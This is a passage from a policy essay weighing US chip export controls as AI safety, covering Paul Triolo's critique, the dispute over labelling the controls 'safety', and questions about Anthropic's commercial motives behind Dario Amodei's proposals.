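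### How safety researchers came to favour chip controls

The idea of governing AI through compute is older than the controls on China. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay by the analyst Paul Triolo, traces it to people worried about dangerous AI. Triolo says the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom indirectly seeded it with early papers on how open AI development should be. The link is loose, since in a passage Triolo quotes, Bostrom thought a small group was more likely to gain a large advantage through a breakthrough in algorithms than by controlling most of the world's computing power.

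The 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, future Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others, focused more on compute. According to Triolo, the early aim was to prevent misuse by anyone, but the focus shifted to China in 2021 and 2022. He attributes much of this shift to CSET, the Georgetown research centre. Its major donors included Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Several former CSET officials worked on export controls in the Biden administration and, Triolo says, heavily influenced Jake Sullivan.

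This history helps explain why many safety researchers and China hawks came to support the same measure, but it does not show that safety researchers caused the controls. Triolo also traces the controls to a belief in Washington that America should exploit "choke point" technologies, which people can hold without any theory about dangerous AI.

Amodei's views have moved in a similar direction. In 2017 he warned that a race between the United States and China "can create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". By December 2025 his company, Anthropic, was urging the US government to preserve the country's lead. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In a 2026 policy paper, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and credited their lead in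 compute partly to export controls.

Amodei could say that the facts have changed, since China now has strong AI companies and a race is under way regardless of what he wants. But if a race makes accidents more likely, as he said in 2017, then being in one is also a reason to want it to end.

### Triolo's case against the controls

Triolo thinks the controls make the worst outcomes more likely. Many American officials believe the first country to build AI as capable as people at most tasks will gain a decisive strategic advantage, one that its rivals can never overcome. Nobody will know exactly when a company is about to reach that point. If Beijing thought American companies were close and relying on chips from Taiwan, it might attack data centres or move against the island when it otherwise would not. Bauschard (2026) makes a similar point about Amodei's essay in *The Race to What?*, writing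 that a large American lead could look to China "like a closing window".

That is a serious objection to a plan meant to widen the lead for three to five years. *Superintelligence Strategy* likewise predicts that superpowers will sabotage a rival that gets too far ahead. Amodei's slowdown could reduce the danger if China could see that it was real. Evaluators inside Anthropic would not be enough to convince Beijing, which has little reason to believe an American organisation that works with an American company.

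Triolo also says that the controls have cost chip companies and their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, and that Chinese AI companies have little or no connection with the army. The Pentagon lists several of these companies as linked to the army, though this does not prove that they build weapons. Triolo also wrote that American policy "has blocked" progress on international AI safety. Yet he describes meeting Chinese officials in Paris in February 2025, when they introduced a new network of AI safety organisations. The controls were more than two years old by then, and the hotline followed in 2026. The controls seem to have made cooperation harder without preventing it.

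In place of the controls, Triolo recommends regular talks between the US and Chinese governments, Chinese membership of industry safety groups, and lighter restrictions on chips that run finished models, to build confidence. The US government relaxed its restrictions on such chips a few months later, when it let Nvidia sell the H20, but it asked for revenue in return rather than help on safety. Triolo also wants all developers to release their models' weights. This would let everyone see how far each country had got, but also give the models to criminals, whom compute governance was originally meant to stop.

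Some people who work on AI safety share his worry about the race. Richard Ngo objected in 2025 when Mowshowitz defended the Diffusion Rule by appealing to America's interest in winning. A reasonable defence of Mowshowitz is that he was showing people who already wanted to win that their own goal called for chip controls. But officials may remember the part about winning and forget the rest. The defence also does not apply to Amodei, who says he himself believes a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises him for combining that fear with warnings about the "unimaginable power" that AI will give whoever holds it.

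### Should anyone call export controls "AI safety"?

*Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply published by the newsletter Silicon Ranch, summarises Zilan Qian's argument in her post "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'". Some American researchers had shared their work on export controls with Chinese people and assumed that they would support it. Qian thinks that calling export controls "AI safety" offends the Chinese experts whom safety researchers most need to persuade, and makes them suspicious of proposals unrelated to chips. She cites a Chinese saying, "your butt decides your head", which means that people's views depend on their position.

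The reply agrees about the offence but not about the name. It argues that limiting the spread of chips improves safety, because the risk of catastrophe falls when fewer people control powerful AI. People in different countries cannot agree on who should keep the chips. The reply ranks containment combined with talks first, containment alone second, and talks alone third. It compares the combination to nuclear policy, in which governments try to stop the spread of weapons and also cooperate on reactor safety.

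The comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves out what countries got in return for giving up nuclear weapons, which was a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. China has had no comparable offer on chips, though the reply suggests one possibility, the supervised rental of computing power. The reply also concedes that there is no clear safety reason to hold back Chinese models at their present level. That is a large concession, since the controls are meant to hold those models back.

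Qian's practical point therefore holds even if the reply is right about risk. Calling a measure "safety" suggests that it benefits everybody, but the chip controls deliberately leave one country worse off. An American who told Chinese colleagues that the controls were meant to keep China behind, and explained why, would at least not seem to be hiding that aim.

The reply also expresses hope that different organisations can split the work, with RAND handling export controls while METR or Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, talks to Chinese researchers. This split is sensible, but Amodei made it harder by asking for chip controls and cooperation in the same essay. He also named METR as a model for the evaluators, so Chinese researchers may now associate METR with a company that wants to restrict their access to chips.

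### What Anthropic stands to gain

Chinese critics say Anthropic's real motive is money. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the *Global Times* that cheap, open Chinese models were challenging Anthropic, so restrictions on Chinese companies would protect its advantage. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who says he once worked with Amodei, thinks a company gains status and a higher valuation if the public sees its product as deciding the fate of nations. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time.

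Some Americans agree. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was making a case to stop open models and concentrate power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but says that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic and that he is "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf is especially doubtful about the evaluators, because he expects them to apply for jobs at the company they are checking if they earn far less than the engineers at the next desk. He thinks bank supervisors are effective because the law requires them and regulators can impose large fines.

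Anthropic can answer that its China policy has cost it sales. In September 2025 it barred companies anywhere that are majority-owned from China from using its models, which Chhabra said no other leading developer had done. Amodei also called for chip restrictions in 2024, long before the share sale. But the ban makes it harder for Chinese companies to distil Anthropic's models, so it may protect more revenue than it loses.

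The bootleggers-and-Baptists model fits Anthropic less neatly than it fits most companies, because Anthropic would be both the campaigner and the business. The chip controls would hurt its Chinese competitors and do little harm to Anthropic. A binding speed limit would hurt Anthropic much more, because it has one of the two strongest public models and would have to hold back successors that customers want to buy. Amodei includes both policies in his November outline and accepts Karpf's point that evaluators need the force of law. His sincerity would be tested most if Congress passed the chip controls but dropped the speed limit, because Anthropic would then have to decide whether to slow down while OpenAI and Google did not.
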